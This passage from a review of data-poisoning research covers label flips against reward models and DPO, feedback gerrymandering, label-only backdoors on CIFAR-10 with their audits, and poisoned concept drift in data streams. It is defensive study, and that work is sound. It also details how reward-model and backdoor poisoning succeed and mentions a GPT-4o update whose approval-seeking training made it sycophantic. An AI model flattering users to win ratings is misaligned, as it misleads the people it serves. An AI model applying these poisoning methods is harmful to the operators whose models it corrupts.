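In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) compared random and targeted corruption by training reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers after reversing some of the human choices. The targeted versions reversed either the choices where the preference was clearest or those where it was weakest. The table shows how often the smaller of his two models then picked a different answer than a model trained on the original choices did.

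| Choices reversed in training | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, closest calls | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the 30% of choices that were the closest calls did about twice as much damage as reversing 30% at random. It did almost as much damage as reversing 50% at random, which leaves no information in the choices. As in the majority-vote example from learning theory, it mattered which choices were reversed.

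Close calls are also where honest people make the most mistakes, so an attack concentrated there can look like label noise. But honest people should still get about half of these pairs right, whereas Wu's targeted corruption reversed all of them. A trusted sample of close calls could reveal this difference, though experts may not agree on the right answers.

Asking people to explain their choices may not help. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then justified some of their choices. Sometimes the page secretly swapped the answer they had chosen for the one they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and often gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

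Standard accuracy was a poor warning sign, since randomly reversing 10% of the choices lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests detected corruption at that level but required several trained models. A simpler test worked once corruption reached 20%, but it required a reference known to be clean. Such tests can show that something is wrong with the data, but not which records are bad or whether anyone meant harm.

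Most defences target random errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies a lack of defences against attackers who choose which preferences to reverse, up to a set limit, and proposes some. It also cites a proof that attackers who can only add records may need to add a large number, so results for one type of attack may not apply to another.

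*PLC-DPO* (2026) uses Bayesian posteriors to correct preference labels that look wrong. On one dataset, its answers beat those of ordinary DPO 50% of the time with clean labels, 56.5% with 20% of labels reversed and 72.3% with 30% reversed. Ordinary DPO was trained on the same corrupted data, so these figures show an advantage over a damaged model, not a full recovery. A rival method, ROPO, did almost as well at 30% but won only 25.9% of comparisons with clean labels, so, as with κ, correcting for errors that aren't there can make a model worse.

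*TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain preferences. With 20% of labels reversed at random, it kept 89% of its original win rate on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 81% for ordinary DPO. These results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who targeted pairs of answers that were close in quality.

### Steering a model with truthful ratings

An organiser can steer a model without any false ratings. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated an organiser who used past judgments to predict which people would call each item unsafe, and assigned people to items accordingly. Everyone still judged the same number of items, every item received the same number of judgments, and all the judgments were truthful.

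In one test on chatbot answers, the trained model flagged 72% as unsafe, up from 16%. Three other tests produced increases of only 5 to 9 percentage points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance. On road videos, the organiser could raise or lower hazard scores by about 3.5 points out of 100. Making some assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments reduced this influence.

A search for dishonest raters would find none in this data. Users of a public chatbot choose what to rate, so an organised group could produce a similar effect by encouraging its members to rate only subjects on which their honest opinions suit its purpose.

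### What developers report

Developers have published little about how they filter hostile feedback. Han and colleagues at Meta found that a reward model trained on users' heart reactions penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses a request. Removing such feedback with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

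This approach limits how much user feedback can influence the chatbot, and Meta doesn't have to work out which users are hostile. It would also limit the influence of honest users, and Han and colleagues did not test it against a coordinated attack.

OpenAI describes no filter for hostile feedback in its account of the GPT-4o update. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly judged the model by the same kind of approval it had trained the model to win. OpenAI has since said it will give more weight to expert testing and add specific checks for sycophancy.

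## Auditing labels when an attacker has changed only the labels

Wrong labels on photographs should be easier to find than dishonest preferences between chatbot answers, because a photograph of a truck has a correct label, while people can disagree in good faith about which answer is better. Dey and Islam tested this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* against an attacker who changes only the labels.

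### A backdoor made of wrong labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) introduced the attack, called FLIP, in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They considered datasets labelled by anonymous crowdworkers, where honest labels are noisy enough to hide a colluding group. They changed 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as "truck" and "deer". The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4% of pictures with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

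Most backdoors come from training pictures that contain the trigger, but FLIP creates one without putting the trigger in any training picture. It selects wrong labels that push the model in nearly the same direction during training as pictures with the trigger would.

Dey and Islam changed 1,500 labels, or 3%. In their main example, they tried to make the model mistake trucks for deer when a faint wave pattern was added across the picture. This worked on 99.7% of the truck pictures in the test set, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. In three other versions, the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, cats as dogs, or cars as trucks.

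The wrong labels were highly concentrated in one pair of classes. In the main example, 1,297 of the 1,500 wrong labels were on trucks and 1,209 were "deer", so at least 1,006 trucks were labelled "deer". If 1,500 honest mistakes were spread evenly over the 90 possible combinations of true and wrong class, only about 17 would be trucks labelled "deer". In the dog version, 1,416 of the wrong labels were on dogs and 1,499 were "cat". These labels are even more concentrated, but they are weaker evidence of intent because people also confuse dogs with cats by mistake.

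### Comparing a label with similar pictures

Dey and Islam's audits start from features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for each picture. Similar pictures should have similar lists. The neighbour test finds the 20 pictures with the most similar features and calculates

neighbour score = number of those neighbours with a different label / 20.

If a picture of a truck is labelled "deer" and 18 of its 20 neighbours have a different label, its score is 0.9. The operator deletes every picture that scores above 0.5.

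The prototype test compares the picture with the average features of each class:

prototype score = highest similarity to any class average − similarity to the average of its labelled class.

If a truck mislabelled as a deer has a similarity of 0.7 to the average truck and 0.3 to the average deer, its score is 0.4. About 92% of pictures score zero because the class they are labelled with is their best match. The attacker's labels distort the class averages, so the main version of the test recalculates each average after leaving out the 20% of pictures furthest from it.

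Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used the neighbour approach to correct labels instead of deleting records. Their method gave each record the most common label among its neighbours if a large enough share of them agreed. They tested it on medical records, handwritten digits and spam, with 100 training records each. An attacker who flipped 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 6. After relabelling, the error rate was close to its original level on the medical records and spam, and slightly higher on the digits.

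Relabelling also did slight harm when there was no attack, probably because it changed some correct labels. The operator needed a trusted sample to choose the number of neighbours, and in these tests that sample had 100 records, as many as the training set.

### Features that have learned the wrong labels

Dey and Islam's central experiment kept the labels and the tests the same and changed only the network that supplied the features. They used three sources:

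- the poisoned model itself
- DINOv2, a public image network that never saw any CIFAR-10 labels
- a model of the same design as the poisoned one, trained on the correct labels.

The table gives the results for the attack on dog labels. Average precision is the share of suspect labels that are really bad, averaged over positions down the list. Guessing would give 0.03, because 3% of the labels are bad.

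| Source of features | Neighbour test, AUROC | Neighbour test, average precision | Prototype test, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Model trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Both tests performed close to chance when they used the poisoned model's features. That model had learned to classify the mislabelled dogs as cats, so its features for them resembled those of cats, and their labels matched their neighbours' labels. Gaslight trolls defeated the SafetyMix filters in the same way, because the classifier used to check their labels had been trained on those labels.

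An operator with the correct labels would not need an audit, so the last row is only a control. It rules out the possibility that this type of network simply produces poor features for finding wrong labels.

DINOv2 did not use the labels, but its features were already good for recognising this kind of picture. On CIFAR-10, a picture's nearest neighbours in those features identify the right class 96.3% of the time. The features may be much less useful for medical scans or factory inspections, which Dey and Islam did not test.

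Outside features also have an advantage only in tests that compare a picture with its label. Activation clustering, an older method, splits the pictures within each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious, without checking whether the labels fit. Within the "cat" class, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than guessing. The poisoned model had learned to respond to the trigger, which separated the attacker's pictures from the rest. DINOv2 had not, so the two groups formed from its features were unrelated to the attack.

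### Why training loss is a poor guide

A common way to find honest labelling errors is to look for records with a high training loss, meaning that the trained model gives their labels a low probability. Dey and Islam tried this on the poisoned model. For the attack on trucks, the AUROC was 0.893, but catching 90% of the attacker's labels would have meant deleting about 30% of the correctly labelled pictures (14,382). For the attack on dogs, the AUROC was 0.757, and catching 90% would have meant deleting 61% of the correctly labelled pictures (29,393). To catch the same share, the prototype test on DINOv2 features would have deleted only 69 correctly labelled pictures for trucks and 2,082 for dogs.

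By the end of training, the model has learned to reproduce many of the wrong labels, as GraphRfi's detector did, so those mislabelled pictures no longer have a high loss. Some unusual but correctly labelled pictures still do, and the filter deletes them first.

Random errors and triggers also leave different patterns in the loss. A network learns randomly wrong labels late and one at a time because they follow no rule, but it often learns a trigger early because the trigger is an easy rule that works for every poisoned picture. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a selection rule that relies on this early learning, treating pictures with a low loss in the first five passes through the data as suspicious and those with a high loss as clean.

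They applied the rule to three subsets of ImageNet. Against BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on pictures and changes their labels, the rule's "clean" selection contained about half as many poisoned pictures as a random selection. When a fifth of the labels were randomly wrong instead, the "clean" selection contained 2.3 to 3.7 times as many bad labels as a random selection.

On CIFAR-10, the rule made a similar mistake with random errors, choosing about 4.5 times as many as chance would, but it did no better than random selection against BadNets. The factor of 4.5 is uncertain, because another figure for the same rule would mean that more than 100% of the selected pictures were poisoned.

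*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) describes Confusion Training, which adds trusted pictures with random labels to the training data. These labels stop the model from learning the ordinary classes, but it still learns the trigger because networks learn triggers so readily. Pictures whose given labels the model still predicts are therefore suspected of being poisoned.

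Deleting high-loss records to remove honest errors may leave a trigger-based backdoor in place, while deleting low-loss records may leave the honest errors. FLIP's labels had a somewhat higher loss than correct ones at the end of training. By this measure they looked more like honest mistakes than like a typical backdoor, so high loss would not be evidence that a wrong label is an honest mistake.

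### The cost of each defence

Jha and colleagues tested three defences against FLIP and recommended SPECTRE. Within each class, SPECTRE looks for pictures whose features in the poisoned model differ from the rest in an unusual direction. Dey and Islam reproduced SPECTRE's success on trucks, then compared its downsides with those of the prototype test on DINOv2 features. They deleted the suspects, retrained the model and averaged the results over three training runs.

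| Attack and defence | Pictures deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, prototype test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, prototype test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

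SPECTRE stopped the attack on trucks by deleting a fifth of the pictures in every class. The prototype test deleted less than a third as many and produced a more accurate model.

The difference looks much larger in a separate comparison, without retraining, of how many correctly labelled pictures each defence had to delete to catch at least 90% of the attacker's labels. For trucks, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 and the prototype test 69. For dogs, SPECTRE caught only 85% of the attacker's labels even after deleting half of every class, while the prototype test caught 90%, along with 2,082 correctly labelled pictures.

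A real operator could not count on the figure of 69, because stopping at exactly 90% requires knowing which labels the attacker changed. In the retraining test, the prototype test deleted 2,981 pictures. The attacker had mislabelled at most 1,500 of these, so at least 1,481 were correctly labelled.

SPECTRE would also do better if the operator knew which class the attacker was targeting. When given the class, it caught 83% of the wrong labels on dogs but also flagged 1,739 correctly labelled pictures, roughly in line with the prototype test. An operator who already suspects that someone wants dogs classified as cats might reasonably use SPECTRE.

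Calculating DINOv2 features, running the audit and training the model took 8% longer than training alone. SPECTRE doubled the time because the operator first has to train a model on the poisoned data to get the features.

### A better detector can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also compared several audits that deleted the same number of pictures. One was Confident Learning, a standard method for finding honest labelling errors. It works like the SafetyMix record filter, but flags a label only when the classifier is confident in a different class. Each audit below used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 pictures from the data with mislabelled dogs.

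| Audit | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype test | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The prototype test had the lowest AUROC but produced by far the safest model. With the neighbour test, which had an AUROC of 0.967, the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

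AUROC measures the ranking of the whole list of suspects, but the operator deletes only the top of it. A mislabelled dog at position 4,000 out of 50,000 ranks above more than 90% of the correctly labelled pictures, which is good for the AUROC. But the operator stops deleting at position 2,728, so the wrong label stays in the training data. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list and was a better guide here. Even so, it was nearly equal for the neighbour test and Confident Learning, whose attack success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

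The attack on trucks gave a similar result. It still succeeded 51.3% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 0.2% after the prototype test. Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals between versions of the same test, but some of these are within the normal variation between training runs. For example, trimming the class averages raised the average precision for dogs from 0.673 to 0.727 and the attack success from 23.0% to 25.7%, but separate training runs typically differed by about 2.5 points.

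These rankings can also change when the attacker knows which audit the operator uses.

### Classes that look alike

The prototype test removed the backdoor completely for trucks but not for dogs. To see why, Dey and Islam counted the dog pictures that someone could relabel as "cat" without the neighbour test flagging them, because at least half of each picture's neighbours were cats. They found 265, compared with 82 for cats relabelled as dogs, 72 for cars relabelled as trucks, and zero for trucks relabelled as deer.

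After the prototype test, attack success was between 24% and 25% in all three cases where the count was above zero, whatever its size. Part of the remaining success in the dog version was ordinary error, since a model trained on correct labels also classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats. In CIFAR-10, 29 combinations of classes have a count of zero, but Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them, so it may be too early to say that a zero count makes the audit reliable.

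The audit is weakest on the pictures that honest people are most likely to mislabel, such as dogs that look like cats, which makes it harder to tell mistakes from malice. A truck labelled "deer" gives clearer evidence that the label is wrong and that the error was not an easy one to make.

All these experiments used CIFAR-10, one network design and 1,500 wrong labels. Dey and Islam also tried a different trigger, a small patch in one corner, but the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time. The original paper had placed patches in all four corners and reported 99.9% success. Dey and Islam drew no conclusions about defences from this test.

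### How clean a trusted sample must be

Dey and Islam's operator had no trusted sample. Many other defences need one, and Zeng and colleagues examined what happens when a few bad records get into it. The table shows five defences, each tested with a pure sample and then a contaminated one.

| What the defence does | Bad records in the sample | Measure | Pure sample | Contaminated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
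| Finds poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | Poisoned pictures found | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| Finds backdoored models (MNTD) | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Removes backdoors (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Removes backdoors (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| Trains on noisy labels (MW-Net) | 20 of 100 | Ordinary accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

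A single poisoned picture ruined the first defence. In the last row, the bad records had ordinary wrong labels, and even at 20% the model stayed above the 70% accuracy it achieved with no defence. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports a backdoor detector that remained robust with up to 30% of its clean sample mislabelled. The comparison is rough because the defences differ and have different goals, but it suggests that honest mistakes in a trusted sample may do much less damage than poison.

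Zeng and colleagues then asked whether people could assemble a clean enough sample. Each annotator checked 1,000 pictures, of which 100 were poisoned. As mentioned earlier, annotators in this study missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures that were correctly labelled. In the label-only test, where the poisoned pictures had wrong labels, they caught about 92% of them but also wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean pictures. At those rates, an annotator would flag about 92 poisoned pictures and 82 clean ones.

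When the attacker had both added a trigger and changed the label, the annotators missed 10.8% of the poisoned pictures. At that rate, an annotator would accept about 11 poisoned pictures along with roughly 818 clean ones, a contamination rate of 1.3%. I-BAU failed at a contamination rate of 0.8%.

The "attack" in the label-only test was a set of random wrong labels, which is how researchers usually simulate honest noise. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that someone who looks at one picture at a time would find targeted errors as hard to spot as random ones. That may be true if the attacker chooses pictures at random within a class, but less so if they choose dogs that look like cats. The annotators only judged whether the label fitted the picture, so the study does not show that they could recognise malice.

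### Selecting clean records automatically

Existing automatic methods did no better at producing a pure sample. Zeng and colleagues used five of them to try to select 1,000 clean pictures from CIFAR-10 under four attacks, and measured how many of the 100 chosen from the attacked class were clean. Against BadNets, a random selection would have been 67% clean, and the best method's selection was 76% clean. Several methods did worse than chance against at least one attack.

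Meta-Sift searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. If most of the data is clean, the clean records should end up together, because poisoned ones do not follow the same pattern. Meta-Sift repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the pictures, then selects the records that consistently appear clean. In all 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10, which included random and targeted wrong labels, the 1,000 pictures it selected contained no poison.

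Meta-Sift does not need to determine intent because it can leave out any doubtful record. An operator who needs only 1,000 of 50,000 records can discard many honest ones and still have enough. But the method becomes less reliable for larger samples, and Zeng and colleagues recommend it for selecting up to about 5% of a dataset.

A sample of the most consistent records probably contains few difficult ones, so using it to estimate how often honest people make mistakes would give too low a figure. With that figure, the Bayesian methods described earlier would make honest users who label difficult records look more suspicious than they should.

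### Starting from two known attacks

SAGE, the method by Han and colleagues that came up earlier in connection with correctly labelled poison, needs a much smaller trusted sample. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, it used 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar each remaining picture is to these 22. The score is

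poison score = total weight of the verified poisoned pictures / total weight of all verified pictures,

where a verified picture has more weight if it is more similar to the one under examination. SAGE deletes a picture if its score is at least 0.5.

A picture equally similar to all 22 examples would score 2/22, or about 9%. This works like a prior, although only 1% of the training pictures were poisoned. To reach a score of 0.5, the two poisoned examples must together weigh as much as the 20 clean ones, so on average each needs ten times the weight of a clean one.

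Without a defence, the three attacks that use no trigger succeeded in between 15% and 100% of trials on CIFAR-10. With SAGE, the rate was at most 5%. Another method, EPIC, matched SAGE's 5% in one test but deleted 20,174 pictures on average, compared with 897 for SAGE.

The results were weaker in other tests. Four backdoor attacks with triggers still succeeded 13–46% of the time, compared with 90–94% before. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of the 250 poisoned pictures and deleted 61 clean ones. Attack success still fell from 30% to 10%, so in that case the operator did not need to find all the poison to weaken the attack.

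Ordinary accuracy also fell in some tests. When Han and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the cleaned CIFAR-10 data, its accuracy was about 90%, down from 95%. Deleting less than 2% of the pictures would not normally lower accuracy that much, and most of the other defences showed a similar drop, so the training procedure may have caused part of it.

SAGE deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures when the verified clean examples were selected at random, compared with about 200 in the same experiment when there were two from each class. A random selection can leave a class with no verified example, so SAGE has nothing clean to compare that class's honest pictures with. On a website, contributions from unusual but honest users could be deleted for the same reason.

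Finding the two poisoned examples may require checking many pictures. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, an expert who never made mistakes would have to check about 200 at random to find two. An inspector who caught only 14% of the poisoned pictures, like the annotators in the Meta-Sift study, would have to check about 1,400 and would wrongly flag more than 100 clean ones. Han and colleagues assumed a more careful forensic examination and did not test what happens when the verified examples contain mistakes.

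### Honest errors and poison in the same dataset

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, tested backdoors and random label errors together. They gave 9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures a trigger and a wrong label, and another 10% randomly wrong labels. Zeng and colleagues tested the two separately, and neither Dey and Islam nor Han and colleagues describe adding honest labelling errors to their poisoned data.

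Their own method asks a model that handles both images and text a series of questions about each picture, such as whether the object could fly, and checks whether the answers fit the label. It found 99.4% of all bad pictures and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the good ones. But it flags poisoned pictures and honest mistakes for the same reason, which is that their labels don't fit.

Zhu and colleagues also report that methods designed to find poison did badly on a mixture of poisoned pictures and honest errors. Confusion Training found 97.9% of the bad pictures when they were all poisoned, but only 47.3% in the mixture. Another method, SCAn, fell from 95.5% to 46.3%.

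These two methods may have succeeded at finding the poison. Poisoned pictures made up 9 of every 19 bad ones, so a detector that flagged all the poison and none of the honest mistakes would score 47%, almost exactly what these methods scored. Both also flagged few good pictures, 0.6% for Confusion Training and 1.6% for SCAn. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues do not give separate results for poison and noise, but the scores stayed between 44% and 51% for all six attacks, which would be quite a coincidence if the methods were not catching mainly poison.

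If the inference is right, an operator could use one method to find all the wrong labels and another to find those connected with a trigger. The remaining wrong labels would probably be honest mistakes. Both poison detectors needed a trusted sample of about 2,000 pictures. SPECTRE, which did not use one, flagged good and bad pictures at almost the same rate.

This would not help against FLIP, because none of its training pictures contains a trigger. Suppose honest people had mislabelled another 2,500 pictures in Dey and Islam's data. Even an audit that found every wrong label would then list 4,000 labels, 1,500 of them from the attacker. Deleting all 4,000 would protect the model, but banning the people who supplied them would mostly punish honest mistakes. To tell the two groups apart, the operator would need other evidence, such as an improbable number of trucks labelled "deer" or each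 account's labelling history.

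## Data streams in which an attacker imitates a change in behaviour

When a live service trains a model on its users' data, the labels arrive continuously, as a data stream. The correct label for a photograph of a truck stays the same, but honest users' behaviour changes, so an audit can't treat the correct answers as fixed and the model has to keep learning. An attacker can exploit this by supplying records that look like the start of such a change, which is known as concept drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) examines how a model could follow real drift without also following false drift.

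An attacker can cause real changes in a data stream as well as false ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In evasion, fraudsters make their transactions look more legitimate. The transactions are still fraud, so a model with correct labels should learn from the change. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data itself, so the model should not learn from the change.

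A real change in behaviour and an imitated one call for opposite responses, but an automatic system may treat them alike. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* describes a phishing detector that detected a simulated campaign of disguised links within 18 seconds, then retrained on recent data that included them and deployed the new model in another 27 seconds. That was the right response to evasion, but if the attacker had also controlled the labels, retraining so quickly would have helped the attacker.

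### How drift detectors work

A drift detector monitors a stream and decides when the model needs replacing. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the best known, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It compares each prediction with the label that arrives afterwards and keeps a running error rate, p. After i records, the standard deviation of that rate is

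s = √(p × (1 − p) / i).

DDM stores the model's error rate p and its standard deviation s from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and declares drift when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. It then trains a new model on the records that arrived between the warning and the declaration.

Suppose a spam filter has disagreed with 10% of its first 1,000 labels, its best result so far. The stored s is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the filter then disagrees with 30% of new labels, DDM gives a warning after about 50 of them and declares drift after about 104. The new filter learns from the 55 or so records between the warning and the drift declaration, so whoever supplied those records has a lot of influence over it.

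Subscribers may have changed their minds about what counts as spam. Or an attacker may have started flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which also produces 30% disagreement (a quarter of 90% plus three quarters of 10%). DDM uses only the sequence of agreements and disagreements, which can be the same in both cases.

DDM works well when the change is honest. In one artificial test with three successive rules, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On Australian electricity prices, a model trained on all the past data had an error rate of 18.7% for the following day. With DDM the rate was 10.4%, as good as with the best training period Gama and colleagues could find by searching with access to the correct answers. On census data collected at a single time, DDM never declared drift.

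*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values, such as errors, and tries cutting it at different points. If the averages on either side of a cut differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN declares a change and discards everything before the cut. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on its rates of false positives and false negatives, but they count an alarm as a false positive only when nothing has changed, so an alarm set off by an attacker counts as a correct detection.

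Korycki and Krawczyk describe more than a dozen other detectors and find that they share this limitation. These detectors measure how far new data differ from old data, regardless of who caused the difference. In federated learning, participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) defines "client drift" in this setting as a difference between one participant's data and everyone else's. This definition covers deliberate attacks, labelling errors and honest changes.

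### Noise, scattered poison and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk assume that honest noise in a stream has no underlying pattern. They divide poisoning into two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted records, such as real records with flipped labels. In concept-based poisoning, the corrupted records together form a believable but false pattern.

In instance-based poisoning of a spam filter, an attacker might scatter wrong labels over every kind of message. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker might use several hundred fake users who all mark loan adverts "not spam", as if subscribers had begun to want them. A search for outliers would probably miss these false records, because each has many neighbours with the same label. Concept-based poisoning also takes more knowledge, since the attacker has to know what a plausible change would look like.

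Noise and a false concept are harder to tell apart in practice than in definition, because honest errors also have patterns. Honest people confuse dogs with cats far more often than trucks with deer. If a site rewords its labelling instructions badly, hundreds of honest users may make the same mistake in the same week, and their records will form a coherent false concept without any attacker.

One of the two main ways false drift can do harm is by making a model adapt when honest behaviour has not changed. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* describes a test in which an attacker used a loudspeaker to disturb a vibration sensor. The monitoring system declared drift and trained a new model on the disturbed readings. It kept this model alongside its model of normal vibration after the speaker was switched off.

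An attacker can also block adaptation by waiting until honest behaviour is changing and then supplying records that contradict the change, so that the model learns the new pattern slowly or not at all. Where an operator pays experts to label the most informative records, false drift can waste time and money. The false records look informative because they look new, so the operator pays for experts to review them even if the experts then recognise them as false.

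Korycki and Krawczyk say that instance-based poisoning won't trigger a false drift alarm, though it may distort the response to real drift. In the DDM example, such poisoning did trigger a false alarm because the flipping started suddenly. Their claim is more plausible for flips at a constant rate, which raise the error rate from the beginning.

### A network that learns what is normal

Their own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns how probable different records are. One layer of units holds a record's features and another holds its label. A hidden layer between them learns which features and labels tend to occur together. Each combination of active units has an energy:

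energy = −(sum of the active units' biases) − (sum of the weights between connected active units).

The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−energy), so a combination with energy 2 lower than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

The detector takes the stream in mini-batches of 25 to 100 records. For each record, it calculates the hidden layer from the features and label, then reconstructs the features and label from that layer. The reconstruction error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the original and reconstructed values. Suppose an email has two features, 1 and 0, and the label "spam". If the network reconstructs the features as 0.9 and 0.2 and gives "spam" a probability of 0.7 and "not spam" 0.3, the error is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09), or 0.48. If it gives "spam" a probability of only 0.3, the error is 1.01.

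The detector averages the error over each mini-batch and fits a straight line to the recent averages. It uses a method borrowed from ADWIN to set how many batches to include. For example, averages of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46 have a slope of 0.02 per batch. One odd batch should affect the slope less than it affects a single average.

The detector uses a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps to forecast another, to decide whether drift has occurred. It signals drift unless the earlier trend helps to forecast the later one. This rule is odd because the error in a stable stream may fluctuate at random, which leaves little to forecast, and Korycki and Krawczyk do not explain why the detector would not signal drift in that case.

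The network also learns from each mini-batch:

change in a weight = learning rate × (how often its two units are active together in the data − how often they are in the reconstruction).

Poison can enter the detector itself at this step, so Korycki and Krawczyk changed the training in two ways. The first change, a robust gradient, multiplies the data's contribution by a factor meant to limit the influence of extreme records. As printed, the factor estimates the typical classification loss in the batch, so it would be close to zero for a batch the network classified perfectly and larger for a batch full of wrong labels. This is the opposite of the stated aim, and the program they tested presumably works differently.

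The second change adds a simple model of noise and an on-off gate for each input. When an input seems to come from the noise model, the gate closes and the network does not learn from that input.

Both changes reduce the influence of records that don't fit what the network has already learned, including the first records of real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that a model which treats everything new as corrupt can never adapt. The network adapts to real drift only if the drift lasts long enough, or involves enough records, to overcome this reduced influence.

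### Knowledge that changes with every batch

The network's weights act much like a prior. Before each mini-batch, they encode an estimate, learned from earlier records, of which records are likely. The reconstruction error measures how badly the new records fit that estimate, and training then updates the weights for the next batch. Unlike the recommender PDR, which repeatedly passed over the same ratings, this detector gets new evidence with each batch.

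But the method has no prior probability that a change is an attack, which matters most here. PDR gave every user a probability of being fake, whereas the Boltzmann machine estimates only how probable a record is. An improbable record may come from an attacker or from an honest user with a new opinion.

A probability of attack would not be enough by itself, either. If attackers imitate honest changes well enough, the records do not change that probability, as with the attacker who matched honest users' error rate. The operator would need other evidence, such as the age of the accounts or whether trusted users have changed their labels too.

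### Tests on twelve streams

Korycki and Krawczyk found no real examples of adversarial drift to test on, so they added false records to 12 existing streams. Six were artificial, with known types of drift and 1 to 3 million records each. The other six came from protein research, particle physics, laboratory sensors and network security, and had between 2.3 and 9.6 million records each. None of the 12 consisted of ratings or opinions from the public.

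For instance-based poisoning, they flipped the labels of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of records, chosen at random. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 false concepts of 250 records each. At most, this added 25,000 records, or 2.5% of the smallest streams and about 0.26% of the largest. They generated the false concepts with software for artificial streams, and it is unclear how that software produced believable records about proteins or particle collisions.

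The random label flips in the first experiment have no target or pattern, and careless labellers would produce the same errors. That experiment therefore shows how the detectors cope with honest errors, and only the second resembles a planned attack.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the detector with five others: EDDM and RDDM, which are both derived from DDM, and ECDD, FHDDM and WSTD. Each detector controlled when to update the same type of classifier, a decision tree that learns from streams. They tuned the settings of every detector for every stream, which makes the comparison fairer.

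They scored the results with a measure of their own, Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). For one level of poisoning it is

RLR = (accuracy on the clean stream − accuracy on the poisoned stream) / accuracy on the clean stream.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, RLR is 0.25. A lower RLR should be better, since it means the classifier lost less accuracy. But the new detector has the highest RLR figures in every table, and Korycki and Krawczyk rank it first because of them.

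The printed formula for combining five levels of poisoning takes a weighted average and then divides by five again, so the result could never exceed 0.2. But the published figures go up to 0.95.

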